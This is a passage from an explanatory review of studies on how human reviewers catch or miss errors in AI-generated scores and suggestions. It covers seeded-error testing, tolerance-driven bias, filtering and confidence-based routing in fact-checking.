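The researchers varied three things, with two options each, to create eight conditions. Some workers had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong. Half of the workers could earn a bonus for being among the most accurate tenth. The researchers also asked many of the workers about their attitudes to AI a week beforehand.

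| Factor | Result on the last seven tables |
|---|---|
| Having to enter the right figure | Fewer corrections, more undercorrection and less overcorrection; accuracy of 68%, compared with 66% without the requirement |
| Three wrong suggestions at the start | No meaningful effect |
| Chance of a £0.75 bonus | No meaningful effect |
| Favourable attitude to AI | Fewer corrections, more undercorrection and lower accuracy |

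Accuracy here is the share of suggestions that workers correctly accepted or rejected. Four of the last seven suggestions were wrong, so an accuracy of 66–68% is only modestly better than the 57% a worker would have scored by rejecting all seven.

Having to enter a figure made workers accept more wrong suggestions, but they also rejected fewer right ones, so their overall accuracy did not fall. The two-point gain in the table disappeared when the researchers controlled for workers' characteristics and time on the task. Beck and colleagues think that workers were avoiding extra effort. Some workers may also have looked for the right figure and found that the suggestion was right. The requirement is harmful wherever a missed error does more harm than an unnecessary change. The researchers suggest having some people judge the suggestions and others correct the ones they reject.

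It is surprising that early errors had no effect, because the translators in the pre-filling study accepted fewer of GPT-4's marks after a document with a planted error. Those errors were strings of random words, which are hard to miss. A crowdworker who did not notice that the first three suggestions were wrong had no reason to trust the next one less.

We can't learn much about incentives from such a small bonus. An average worker had a one-in-ten chance of winning £0.75, so the bonus added an expected 7.5 pence or so to the £1.95 everyone received.

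Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than anything else the researchers measured, including age, sex and ethnicity. Sceptical workers missed fewer wrong suggestions, although they also rejected more right ones. However, the experiment favoured sceptics, because most of the suggestions were wrong. A worker who became 10 percentage points more likely to reject any suggestion, right or wrong, would gain 1.4 points of accuracy in this experiment, but would lose 9 points if only 5% of suggestions were wrong. An organisation that chose sceptical reviewers to check a very accurate model could therefore get worse scores. The researchers also could not assign attitudes at random, so sceptics may have differed from other workers in ways the survey did not measure.

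Workers caught some kinds of error far more often than others. They corrected 82% of mistyped or invented figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or scope. They caught only 31% of the errors that required them to apply the accounting rules, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen. On one table, the suggestion was right but looked wrong to anyone who did not know the difference between two ways of reporting Scope 2 emissions. Only 21% of workers accepted it, so a lack of knowledge can lead workers to reject correct suggestions as well as miss wrong ones.

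Beck and colleagues had no group that read the tables without suggestions, so their experiment cannot show how many errors workers missed because they had seen a wrong figure and how many they would have made anyway.

### Teachers and a mark that was three points off

The experiment by Goulas and colleagues shows how much of the error in a score can remain after review, even when the right score is easy to work out. All 1,339 Greek teachers saw a wrong mark of 5 out of 10, randomly labelled as coming from "AI" or a "colleague", beside a list showing which of the student's five answers were correct. For about half of the teachers, four answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8 and the 5 was too harsh. For the others, only one was correct, so the fair mark was 2 and the 5 was too generous.

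Each teacher then gave her own mark. The table shows how far these marks were from the fair one on average, in either direction. The last column adjusts for the teachers' subject, county and personal characteristics.

| Fair mark | Average distance, "colleague" label | Average distance, "AI" label | Adjusted effect of the AI label (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (the 5 was too harsh) | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
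| 2 (the 5 was too generous) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the mark was too harsh, the AI label left teachers' marks further from the fair mark. Goulas and colleagues report a 22% increase in this distance, based on the adjusted effect, but the raw averages differ by only 0.20 points, or 14%. Adjustment usually changes little in a randomised experiment with well-balanced groups, so this gap makes the size of the effect less certain than the 22% figure implies. The interval includes both estimates.

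The label made no significant difference when the mark was too generous, though the confidence interval includes effects in either direction larger than the one for harsh marks. But the difference between the two cases was statistically significant in a combined analysis, which supports the conclusion that teachers treated harsh and generous AI marks differently.

The label matters less than the gap that remained, under both labels, between the teachers' marks and the fair mark of 8, even though the page listed which answers were correct. Some teachers may have skimmed the list. Others may have thought the work deserved less than an 8, but the results were similar when the researchers moved the fair mark up or down by a point. No group marked the work without seeing the 5, so we can't tell how much of the remaining error came from anchoring.

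The label's effect on harsh marks appeared mainly among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or considered themselves good with technology. This fits Beck and colleagues' finding that people who like AI miss more of its errors. But the differences between subgroups are uncertain, and Goulas and colleagues advise caution.

The paper's explanation for the effect is also uncertain. After marking, teachers rated the grader's ability, fairness and other qualities. The paper attributes 73% of the AI label's effect on harsh marks to perceived ability, because it says teachers considered the AI more competent. Yet it reports that teachers rated human graders as more able than AI in both cases. If so, perceived ability should have made teachers less willing to accept the AI's mark.

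Every AI mark in the experiment was wrong, so the experiment could show whether teachers left wrong marks in place, but not whether they would change correct ones. A teacher who distrusted every AI mark would have looked like an excellent reviewer. The same researchers have registered a follow-up, *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading* (2025), which tests whether teachers can tell good AI advice from bad.

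### Experts who overrode the machine

Call workers at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, coped better with wrong scores. They decided which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate, helped by a statistical tool that used administrative records to give each case a risk score from 1 to 20. After the tool's launch, the county discovered that a technical fault had entered some data as zeros, so workers had sometimes seen the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used this accident to compare the workers' decisions with the scores the tool should have shown.

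The workers were good at noticing when a score was too low. Among calls that showed a score of 11 to 15, they chose to investigate almost 60% of those whose risk the tool had underestimated, compared with about 30% of the others. The investigations supported these decisions. More than half of the investigated families with an underestimated score later received services, compared with 15% of the rest.

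Workers were less successful when the score was too high. The tool labelled the riskiest calls as mandatory investigations, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to turn one down. They investigated 66% of the calls with this label, overriding 43% of the wrong labels and about a third of the right ones. Overriding a right label was not necessarily a mistake, because workers also had to consider factors other than risk, such as whether there had been a recent investigation.

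De-Arteaga and colleagues believe it helped that the workers could look up the original records, which still showed the missing information. The workers had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Those who have always had a score in front of them may not do as well. The study was not an experiment, and most of the displayed scores were correct or nearly so. But the errors and the decisions were real, which is rare in this research.

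Experts can also trust a machine too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave professional radiologists predictions from an AI system and found that their average performance did not improve. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and wrongly treated them as independent of what they already knew. The evaluators in the Ghanaian hiring study may also have trusted GPT-4 too little.

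### Why some reviewers catch more errors than others

Expertise helps when it is relevant to the error. The crowdworkers could recognise a mistyped figure but not a misapplied accounting rule, while the call workers knew how to interpret a family's records. But general experience does not guarantee good checking. The Greek teachers had an average of 20 years in the profession, and the radiologists undervalued good advice despite their professional training.

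Errors are easier to catch when something on the screen contradicts them. This explains much of why crowdworkers caught 82% of mistyped figures but only 31% of errors involving the rules. It may also explain why call workers noticed missing data. But much of the error in the Greek teachers' mark remained, even though the evidence against it was right beside it. Evidently, reviewers who notice an error may still not fully correct it if they think the score is close enough or hesitate to move far from it.

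None of these studies deliberately varied reviewers' workload, so the evidence about its effect is weaker. Beck and colleagues found that workers who spent longer on the task caught more errors and were more accurate, although they also rejected more correct suggestions. The workers chose their own pace, so the extra time may not have caused these differences. What reviewers do with their time probably matters too. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which 36 people supervised an AI coding agent. They felt confident but missed defects that produced no visible symptoms, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that could have exposed the problem.

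The effort of making a correction can also discourage reviewers. Crowdworkers who earned about £2 for the whole task made fewer corrections when they had to type a single number to make one. Call workers, however, overrode about a third of the mandatory labels, even though they needed a supervisor's approval each time. They had a much stronger reason to make the effort, because a wrong decision could have left a child in danger or put a family through an unnecessary investigation.

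### Planting errors to measure detection

An organisation can test its reviewers by planting wrong pre-scores, called seeded errors, among the real ones and counting how many the reviewers catch. The evaluator needs to know the right score for each planted item and must restore it afterwards. She should also include items with pre-scores she knows are right, since a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every planted error.

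Suppose a researcher plants 50 wrong scores and reviewers catch 35. The detection rate is 35/50, or 70%, and the undercorrection rate is 30%. The standard error of a proportion *p* from *n* items is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which here is 0.065. The 95% confidence interval, 1.96 standard errors on either side, is 57% to 83%. The Wilson method, which is more reliable for small samples, gives 56% to 81%, so these reviewers could be missing between 19% and 44% of such errors. Narrowing the interval to ±5 percentage points would take about 320 planted errors.

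Both intervals assume that the results for different planted errors are independent. If ten reviewers each see five of the errors, and some reviewers are much more careful than others, the intervals are too narrow. With a correlation of 0.2 between results from the same reviewer, the simple interval would widen to about 53% to 87%.

The detection rate also gives an estimate of how many real errors remain. If reviewers catch 70% of planted errors and correctly changed 70 real pre-scores, there were probably about 100 real errors, so they missed about 30. With the Wilson interval for the detection rate, the estimated number missed ranges from about 17 to 54. This works only if the planted errors are as hard to notice as the real ones.

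Planted errors are often easier to catch than real ones, which makes reviewers seem more vigilant than they are. The crowdworkers would have caught about 41 of the 50 planted errors if all had been mistyped figures, but only about 16 if all had involved the accounting rules. If an evaluator planted only obvious errors and measured a detection rate of 70%, and reviewers corrected 70 real errors, the evaluator might conclude that 30 remained. If reviewers actually caught only 31% of real errors, about 156 would remain.

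In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) planted errors in the output of an LLM judge that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 videos on ten criteria without seeing the judge's scores. They then saw the judge's scores and reasons, and rated how much they agreed with each score. The researchers had told them that the judge could be wrong, but not that some of the scores were deliberately false.

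The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted scores and 10% of the right ones. The researchers counted a score as right if it was within one point of the correct score. The experts caught 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. Testing only four-point errors would therefore have given nearly twice the detection rate of testing only two-point errors.

Applied to these results, the earlier formula implies that acting on every disagreement, including false alarms, would increase the number of right scores only if more than about 19% of the judge's scores were wrong. Only 6 of the 86 scores the researchers had not altered (7%) were more than a point off, so changing every score the experts disagreed with would probably have spoiled more scores than it fixed. The 7% may be too low, because the person who decided on the correct scores had read the judge's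 comments.

The experts revised their own scores in only 21% of cases after seeing a planted error, compared with 17% when the judge was right. Dong and colleagues say that experts often recognised a problem without changing their ratings. But each expert had already recorded a blind score, so one who rejected the judge's score could keep her own. In ordinary post-editing, the model's score stays on record unless the reviewer changes it, so the 56% of planted errors that experts did not object to would probably have remained.

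The 44% could still overstate how well the experts would catch the judge's own mistakes. Dong and colleagues used only planted errors that could be identified from the video alone, so that each had a clear answer, but reviewers miss some real errors because they lack subject knowledge. One video about cell division placed DNA copying at the wrong stage. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct when they scored it blind, while the judge flagged the mistake. If the judge had made the same mistake, the experts would probably have missed it.

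Omissions are another kind of error that people may fail to plant. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) tested AI reviewers on 100 errors planted in psychology papers. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. He had created each of the seven missed errors by removing information. His test did not involve human reviewers, but it suggests that planted errors should include missing information as well as false statements. Litvak notes that nobody knows how closely his mix of errors resembles the mix in real papers.

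The best errors to plant are therefore the model's own past mistakes, in roughly the proportions in which it makes them. In the earlier experiment with marketing messages, GPT-4.1 followed an old classifier's real mistakes far more often than random false labels. Human reviewers may also be more likely to accept a model's real mistakes than random ones. Beck and colleagues suggest spreading planted items throughout the task, which would also show whether reviewers become less careful as they tire.

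When a filter selects what reviewers see, the evaluator should plant errors before the filter. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes a similar test for companies that monitor AI agents, based on the share of planted flaws that both the automated monitors and the human reviewers miss. If a filter sends reviewers 60% of the planted errors and they catch 70% of those, the whole process catches 42%. This figure counts errors individually, so it doesn't show whether anyone would notice a pattern in the model's mistakes.

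## Why a systematic bias can pass item-by-item review

A reviewer who judges one item at a time can catch every serious mistake a model makes and still leave its average score wrong, because a bias too small to make her change any single score can still distort the average.

Essays and long answers rarely have a single right score, so a reviewer who would have given a 6 may accept anything from 4.5 to 7.5 as defensible. Her tolerance is then 1.5 points on either side, and a bias can easily be smaller than that. If a model scores every long answer half a point too high and makes no other errors, every score falls within her tolerance. She reasonably approves them all, since careful people often disagree by half a point, and the average stays half a point too high.

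The weakest premise is that the model makes no errors besides the bias. Real models also make random errors, and when one adds to the bias, the total may exceed the reviewer's tolerance. She then corrects the score and removes some of the bias along with the random error.

### How much of the bias remains

Suppose the model's errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of +0.5 points and a standard deviation of 1. The reviewer changes a score only if it is more than 1.5 points from the deserved score, and her corrections are always perfect. She lowers about 16% of scores and raises about 2%. If *μ* is the model's bias, *σ* the standard deviation of its errors and *t* the reviewer's tolerance, the bias after review is

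*μ*[Φ(*b*) − Φ(*a*)] + *σ*[φ(*a*) − φ(*b*)]

where *a* = (−*t* − *μ*)/*σ* and *b* = (*t* − *μ*)/*σ*. Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value, and φ is the height of its curve there. In this case *a* is −2 and *b* is 1, so the remaining bias is 0.41 − 0.19, or 0.22 points. Review has removed a little over half of it.

The table repeats the calculation for models with the same bias but smaller random errors.

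| Standard deviation of the model's errors | Scores lowered | Scores raised | Bias after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 16% | 2% | 0.22 |
| 0.6 | 5% | 0.04% | 0.42 |
| 0.3 | 0.04% | Almost none | 0.50 |

Review removes almost none of the most consistent model's bias, because that model's errors almost never exceed the reviewer's tolerance. Its individual scores are still the most accurate after review, with a typical (root mean squared) error of 0.58 points, compared with 0.70 for the least consistent model. However, the least consistent model gives a more accurate average after this kind of review.

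A stricter reviewer helps only if the model is inconsistent. With a tolerance of 1 point, she would change 38% of the least consistent model's scores, leaving a bias of 0.09, but only 5% of the most consistent model's scores, leaving a bias of 0.45.

Assuming perfect corrections is also optimistic, as the Greek teachers' marks showed. If the reviewer moves each unacceptable score only to the nearest one she can accept, she changes the same scores as before, but the remaining bias for the least consistent model is 0.43 instead of 0.22.

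The clock drawings that Zhang and colleagues tested are an example of harmful errors within a small tolerance. The researchers counted a score of 3 or below, out of 5, as a sign of cognitive impairment. GPT-5.4 was within one point of the human score on 89% of the drawings, so a reviewer with a tolerance of one point would have approved those scores. Yet the model gave a 3 or below to about 110 of the 200 drawings that should have scored 4 or 5. Only about 66 of the 597 drawings had errors of more than one point. Even if all 66 were among those 110 and the reviewer corrected them, at least 44 good drawings would still count as signs of impairment.

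### Counting which way the corrections go

One reply to the tolerance argument is that the corrections themselves reveal the bias. In the case with a standard deviation of 1, reviewers lower seven scores for every one they raise, whereas an unbiased model's scores would need about as many corrections in each direction. Among 100 scores, reviewers would lower about 16 and raise 2. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 760 times. The corrections can therefore reveal a bias that no reviewer noticed on any single item, but only if someone counts them by direction. Such a count could have detected GPT-4o's leniency at TREC, which NIST assessors partly corrected by grading more strictly.

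The counts can even give the size of the bias if the errors are normal and the reviewer's tolerance is the same in both directions. Let *z*₁ be the number of standard deviations that cuts off the share of scores she lowers, and *z*₂ the number that cuts off the share she raises. The model's bias before review is then

*t*(*z*₂ − *z*₁)/(*z*₂ + *z*₁)

In the example, *z*₁ is 1 and *z*₂ is 2, which gives 1.5 × 1/3, or 0.5 points. In practice, nobody knows a reviewer's tolerance this precisely, so the direction of the imbalance is more reliable than the size it implies.

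Even the direction of corrections can mislead if a reviewer is more willing to raise scores than to lower them. A teacher may find it easier to give a student an extra point than to explain why she took one away. Suppose she accepts scores up to 2 points too high but only 1 point too low. She will then lower and raise equal shares of the scores in the example, 6.7% each, so the model will appear unbiased if we only count her corrections.

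The count is also of little use with a very consistent model. When the standard deviation is 0.3, reviewing 10,000 scores would produce about four corrections. All four would probably be downward, but even without bias, four corrections would all go in the same direction one time in eight. Comparing the model's scores with a much smaller number of blind scores would provide better evidence.

A total can also hide opposing biases. If a model overrates long answers and underrates short ones, the corrections may cancel out. To detect such biases, organisations need to suspect them first and count corrections separately for each class of items they might affect.

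### Biases that reviewers share with the model

Counting corrections compares the model with its reviewers, so it cannot detect a bias they share. Suppose the model scores long answers half a point too high on average, and the reviewer's own standard is also half a point too high. She accepts any score within 1.5 points of her standard, which means from 1 point too low to 2 points too high. She lowers 6.7% of scores and raises 6.7%. Each corrected score is half a point too high, so the average bias after review is still exactly 0.5 points. Adding reviewers with the same standard would not reveal the bias.

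Human reviewers and LLM judges could share biases toward answers that are long, confident or apparently authoritative, because people also use these traits as shortcuts. A long answer looks thorough, and one that names an expert looks well founded. Zhang and colleagues cite a comparison by Chen and colleagues that found both people and LLM judges susceptible to authority bias, which means giving a claim extra credit because of who appears to support it. The two differed in how they overlooked misinformation. Such a difference can at least produce a disagreement for someone to investigate, but an impressive, irrelevant citation may get past both the model and the reviewer.

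Reviewers probably share only part of the length bias, since the model judges in *PRIMEAPE* often preferred the longer of two answers that people had rated equal. Reviewers could therefore help correct a model's preference for length if they noticed it. A confident tone may be harder to resist for reviewers who don't know the subject well, like the experts in *EduPanel* who missed the mistake about cell division.

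Finding a shared bias requires a standard that doesn't depend on the reviewers' impression of the work. For factual questions, this could be a set of checked answers. To test for a bias toward length or an assertive tone, an evaluator could write two versions of the same answer, one padded or more assertive, and have a different group of reviewers score each version blind. If the padded or more assertive version scores higher, the reviewers have that bias.

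### Errors that a filter hides

Filtering creates a different problem, because reviewers cannot correct items they never see. Suppose a model screens 1,000 answers, 250 of which contain a factual error. It flags 200 answers, 150 correctly and 50 wrongly, and misses the other 100 that contain errors. If reviewers see only the flagged answers and judge them all correctly, they will remove the 50 wrong flags, but the 100 missed errors will remain.

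| | Answers recorded as containing an error |
|---|---|
| Correct number | 250 |
| Model alone | 200 |
| Model with perfect review of flagged answers | 150 |

Perfect review doubled the error in the total. The model's false alarms had offset half of the errors it missed, and the reviewers removed only the false alarms. The individual records did improve, since 50 answers are no longer wrongly flagged.

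Relying on a count of the corrections would make the problem worse. All 50 corrections remove a flag, because the reviewer can't add one to an answer she hasn't seen. Someone who looked at the count would conclude that the model flagged too many answers and might make it flag fewer, although it missed two errors for every correct answer it flagged. A random sample of 100 of the 800 answers she didn't see would be expected to contain 12 or 13 errors, which would show the organisation that its filter was failing.

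### What a marker can see on one essay

University essays are a good test of the tolerance argument, because human markers often disagree by several points. OpRaise's May 2026 report, *AI in University Assessment*, compared Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 with human markers on 761 psychology essays by 125 students at Cambridge, Nottingham and Manchester Metropolitan University. The human marks were out of 100 and came from the universities' ordinary examinations.

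All three models marked towards the middle of the range. On average, they gave several points less than people did to an essay people had marked at 75, and several points more to one marked at 50. The models' average marks matched people's somewhere between the upper 50s and the low 60s. Deborah Talmi, the psychologist who leads the project, told the University of Cambridge (2026) that relying heavily on such models would make grading more uniform and underestimate brilliance.

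The researchers tried 27 prompts for each model. Some described the expected distribution of marks, and some also told the model to avoid the bias. Even the best prompts did not remove it, and neither did combining the three models, so a second model would be a poor check on the first. The models also gave nearly the same marks when they marked 100 of the essays repeatedly over five days. Gemini's marks were identical 99% of the time and GPT-5.4's 84%. A marker who doubted a mark and had the same model mark the essay again would usually get the same result.

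Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (2026) describes a smaller study with a similar pattern. Researchers had two versions of ChatGPT mark 50 undergraduate bioscience essays, using seven marking criteria and four kinds of prompt. The average AI mark was higher than the human average in all but one case. ChatGPT marked weak essays higher than humans did and strong essays lower, and was closest to the human marks on essays in the middle. Overall marks matched fairly well on average, but marks for individual criteria differed considerably.

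The two studies are compatible even though only the second found generous marking overall. A model that draws marks towards the middle is generous to a weak class and harsh to a strong one, so its average bias depends on which students took the exam. In the OpRaise data, the model and the markers agreed near the centre of each university's marks. The markers' corrections would therefore probably balance overall, raising the marks of strong essays and lowering those of weak ones.

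The studies found several kinds of error, and a marker reviewing one essay would notice some much more easily than others.

| Error | Evidence | Would a marker see it on one essay? |
|---|---|---|
| A very large error | One AI mark differed from the human mark by 40 points, according to Times Higher Education | Almost certainly |
| A strong essay marked a few points too low | Typical of essays that people marked at 75 in the OpRaise data | Probably not, except perhaps near a grade boundary |
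| Errors on single criteria that cancel out | Overall marks matched better than marks for single criteria in the bioscience study | Only if she checks each criterion |
| Extra credit for length or varied vocabulary | Small effects on AI marks in the OpRaise data | No, this takes a comparison of many essays |
| Marks that crowd together | The spread of AI marks was 0.47 to 0.82 of the human spread in the OpRaise data | No, a single mark has no spread |

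Small errors can still matter to students. In Britain a mark of 70 usually earns a First, the highest class of degree, so a model that gives 68 to an essay worth 72 puts the essay in a lower class. The combined models chose the same class as the human markers for 63% of essays at Cambridge, 53% at Nottingham and 35% at Manchester Metropolitan.

The tendency towards the middle may be weaker than it looks, because OpRaise sorted the essays by their human marks, which also contain errors. The essays that people marked at 75 probably include more that they overrated than underrated, so a perfect model would mark these essays lower on average. Human errors also widen the spread of human marks. If two markers' marks had a correlation of 0.6, for example, the spread of the deserved marks would be only 0.77 (the square root of 0.6) times the spread of the marks people gave. A ratio of 0.82 is therefore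 weak evidence that a model crowds its marks together.

Human error can't plausibly explain the lowest ratio, 0.47, which came from Gemini's marks at Cambridge. For it to do so, the correlation between human markers would have to be about 0.22. Even a perfect model could then reach a correlation of only 0.47 with their marks, but the combined models reached 0.65. Some of the crowding must therefore come from the model. The same problem affects separate counts of corrections for strong and weak essays. An organisation should sort the essays by some other measure, such as a different examiner's blind mark, rather than by the model's mark or the reviewer's final one.

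The results on length suggest that these markers did not share the models' bias. AI marks rose slightly with the length of an essay, the variety of its vocabulary and the complexity of its sentences, while human marks were almost unrelated to any of these. The markers could therefore have corrected the bias in principle, but a marker reviewing a long essay cannot tell that two of its 66 points came from its length.

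In *The black box of AI assessment* (2026), Christodoulou and Wheadon give a more favourable account of AI marking. They run No More Marking, which provides AI judges to schools, so they have an interest in the result. Their judges compare two pieces of children's writing and choose the better one. AI judges agree with human judges in 82–83% of comparisons, and two human judges agree with each other in about 85%. After each assessment, Christodoulou reads the best essays, the weakest essays and those on which people and AI disagreed most. Most of the large disagreements came from human mistakes, such as pressing the wrong button or misreading poor handwriting.

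Comparing essays in pairs avoids some of the problems in the other studies, because a judge that only chooses a winner can't give both essays overly generous marks or marks that are too close together. It can still prefer longer essays, and Christodoulou and Wheadon give a judge that measures only length as an extreme example of a reliable but invalid one. They also report that AI scores rise with children's age and correlate from one assessment to the next, but this doesn't rule out a milder length bias, because the length of children's writing probably follows the same patterns. Reading the largest disagreements is useful for finding slips, but a small preference that affects every comparison would rarely produce a large disagreement.

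Markers in the two university studies did not see the AI's marks, so neither study tested whether review would have corrected these errors. OpRaise leaves open whether workload would lead markers to defer to the model. It also describes having a person and a model mark independently, with large differences triggering a review. The threshold for review is another tolerance. At Cambridge and Nottingham, the combined models' marks differed from the human marks by an average of 5.2 points, so a threshold of 10 would probably leave most differences unexamined. But because the person marks without seeing the model's mark, the university could still find the bias by averaging all the differences.

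### Whether reviewers take over a model's bias

A reviewer's own standard may also change as she works with a biased model. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested this with an invented disease. Participants looked at images of tissue and decided whether each patient was ill based on whether dark or light cells were more common. Some participants also saw a diagnosis, supposedly from an AI, that was always wrong for images with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones and right for every other kind.

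The task was easy enough that people without the AI's advice misjudged only about 6% of these images. People with the advice misjudged far more, and many kept making the same mistake after the advice stopped. The table includes a later experiment from *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), which used the same task but gave wrong AI advice on images with 60% dark cells.

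| Experiment | Misjudged with the AI's advice | Misjudged after the advice stopped | Misjudged by people who had not yet had advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, second experiment | 35% | 18% | 5–6% |
| 2023, third experiment | 37% | 33% | 7% |
| 2026, third experiment, no warning | 35% | 24% | 4–6% |
| 2026, third experiment, with a warning | 32% | 15% | 4–6% |

In the third experiment of 2023, 81% of participants said they had noticed the AI making errors. Practice did not protect them either. Those who began without advice misjudged 7% of the critical images, then 37% once the advice appeared. The bias also spread to images with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no right answer. People who had already worked with the AI classified an average of 3.7 of five such images in the direction of its bias, compared with 2.7 for those who had not.

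Vicente and Matute offer two explanations. Participants may have learned the AI's mistaken rule, or they may have stopped looking carefully while they had advice and needed time to start again. The results for the evenly divided images fit the first explanation better, since looking carefully at those images could not have settled the answer. If the second explanation is right, the effect should fade as people get used to working without the AI.

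Some participants in the 2026 experiment saw a warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The warning did little while the AI was still giving advice. After the advice stopped, the unwarned group differed significantly from the control group, but the warned group did not. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning reduced the inherited bias. However, the direct test of the warning is to compare the warned and unwarned groups, and they did not differ significantly from each other. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, with 198 participants, people who saw the warning did make fewer errors overall, so it may help, but its effect is uncertain.

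In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) found a similar change in people who always gave their own answer first. Participants saw 12 faces for half a second and said whether the faces looked more sad or more happy on average. They then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. Exactly half of the sets of faces were sadder. The researchers had trained the AI on answers from people who chose "more sad" 53% of the time, and it chose "more sad" 65% of the time.

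Over 300 rounds, participants' first answers moved towards the AI's bias. They chose "more sad" 51% of the time in the first 50 rounds and 61% in the last 50. They gave these answers before seeing the AI's response to the same faces, so they could not have been copying it. Participants who worked with another person's answers did not shift this way. Participants who were told that the AI's answers came from a person also became more biased, but less than those who knew the answers came from an AI.

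Working with a model can improve a reviewer's judgement in the same way. In a second task, participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were going right. An accurate algorithm reduced the average error in their own estimates from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. An algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points raised their average bias from 0.6 to 2.7 points. Relative to each person's starting point, the two effects were about equally large, but participants believed the accurate algorithm had influenced them more. Glickman and Sharot suggest that people who don't realise how much a biased algorithm affects them may be more vulnerable to it.

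None of these experiments involved professional graders or lasted long enough to show a permanent change. The tissue task in the 2026 study took about 13 minutes, and Glickman and Sharot say researchers still need to test how long the effect lasts. An examiner with years of experience may have a firmer standard than someone who learned a rule a few minutes earlier. But the rule for the tissue images was explicit and easy to check, while a marker deciding whether an essay deserves 64 or 68 has much less specific guidance.

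If reviewers' standards do drift, blind scores from people who have spent months checking a model are not fully independent of it. The count of corrections also becomes less reliable. In the constructed case with a standard deviation of 1, a reviewer with the right standard lowers 16% of scores and raises 2%. If her standard moves a quarter of a point towards the model's, she lowers 11% and raises 4%. After another quarter of a point, both figures are 7%, and her approval rate has risen from 82% to 87%. To an organisation watching these figures, the model would seem to be losing its bias, although only the reviewer had changed.

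## What to show reviewers, and in what order

An organisation can choose what reviewers see of a model's work and when they see it, even though it can't easily stop the model from influencing them. A good test of that choice is whether reviewers get more items right when the model is right, and no fewer when it is wrong.

Overall accuracy doesn't settle this. Suppose the model is right on a share *a* of the items. Its help raises reviewers' accuracy by *g* points on those items and lowers it by *l* points on the rest. The overall change is

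*ag* − (1 − *a*)*l*

If *g* is 10 and *l* is 20, reviewers gain 7 points when the model is right on 90% of items but lose 2 points when it is right on 60%. The same display can therefore help reviewers on an easy set of items and hurt them on a hard one.

The test suits cases where the organisation could simply use the model's scores, because reviewers then add value only on the items the model gets wrong. If people have to make every decision anyway, the test may be too strict, since a display that raises overall accuracy could be worth having even if it sometimes misleads them.

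### Sending doubtful verdicts to people

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for fact-checking at Google DeepMind. The 1,918 items were single sentences from answers that Google's chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three specially trained raters had labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label served as the correct answer.

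The fact-checking model was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out word-for-word quotes, explained whether they supported each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted results and took the most common verdict. The model's confidence was the share of the remaining runs that agreed with this verdict, so it ranged from 0.5 to 1.

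The researchers also recruited 475 people online to judge the sentences without the model's help. These people had passed a general competence check but had no particular skill in fact-checking. The researchers then worked out how accurate the results would be if people decided only the sentences on which the model's confidence was 0.62 or lower.

| Who decided | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
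|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority of several people | 80.6% |
| Model | 87.7% |
| Model, with people deciding 280 low-confidence sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing the model's evidence | 91.3% |

The appendix gives 84.7% for the majority vote and doesn't explain the difference, but both figures are below the model's. Routing still helped, because people's majority verdict was right on 71.3% of the 280 doubtful sentences, compared with 60.5% for the model. That is about 30 more correct verdicts, which accounts for the rise from 87.7% to 89.3%. People decided only 15% of the sentences, so routing also takes far less labour than having them judge everything.

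However, about 125 of the model's 236 or so errors never reached a person, because they were on sentences where its confidence was above 0.62. Even if people had judged all 280 doubtful sentences perfectly, overall accuracy would have been only 93.5%. A model that makes the same mistake in all 50 runs has a confidence of 1, so routing by confidence is worst at finding the systematic errors that matter most here. It also requires a confidence measure that tracks accuracy well. This one did so fairly closely, but Jain and colleagues caution that other models may lack such a measure.

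The researchers chose the 0.62 threshold because it was among those that gave the best results on these same sentences. They had no separate test set, so part of the gain could be luck. The risk is smaller because a range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the model alone. It would have been fairer to choose the threshold on half of the sentences and measure accuracy on the other half.

### Quotes, reasons and verdicts

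The model's output had several parts, so Jain and colleagues could test which ones helped. They divided raters from the same pool, including some from the first round, into ten groups of about 72 each. One group worked unaided, and the others saw different parts of the output. The table shows the accuracy of individual raters on the 280 doubtful sentences.

| What raters saw | When the model's verdict was right | When it was wrong | All 280 sentences |
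|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the model | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% follows from the other figures in its row and the model's accuracy of 60.5%.)

Showing raters quotes raised their accuracy by 8 points on sentences where the model was right and did no measurable harm where it was wrong. Adding the model's reasoning and verdicts nearly doubled the gain where the model was right but lowered accuracy by about 16 points where it was wrong. This removed most of the overall benefit, and the remaining difference from unaided raters was not statistically significant.

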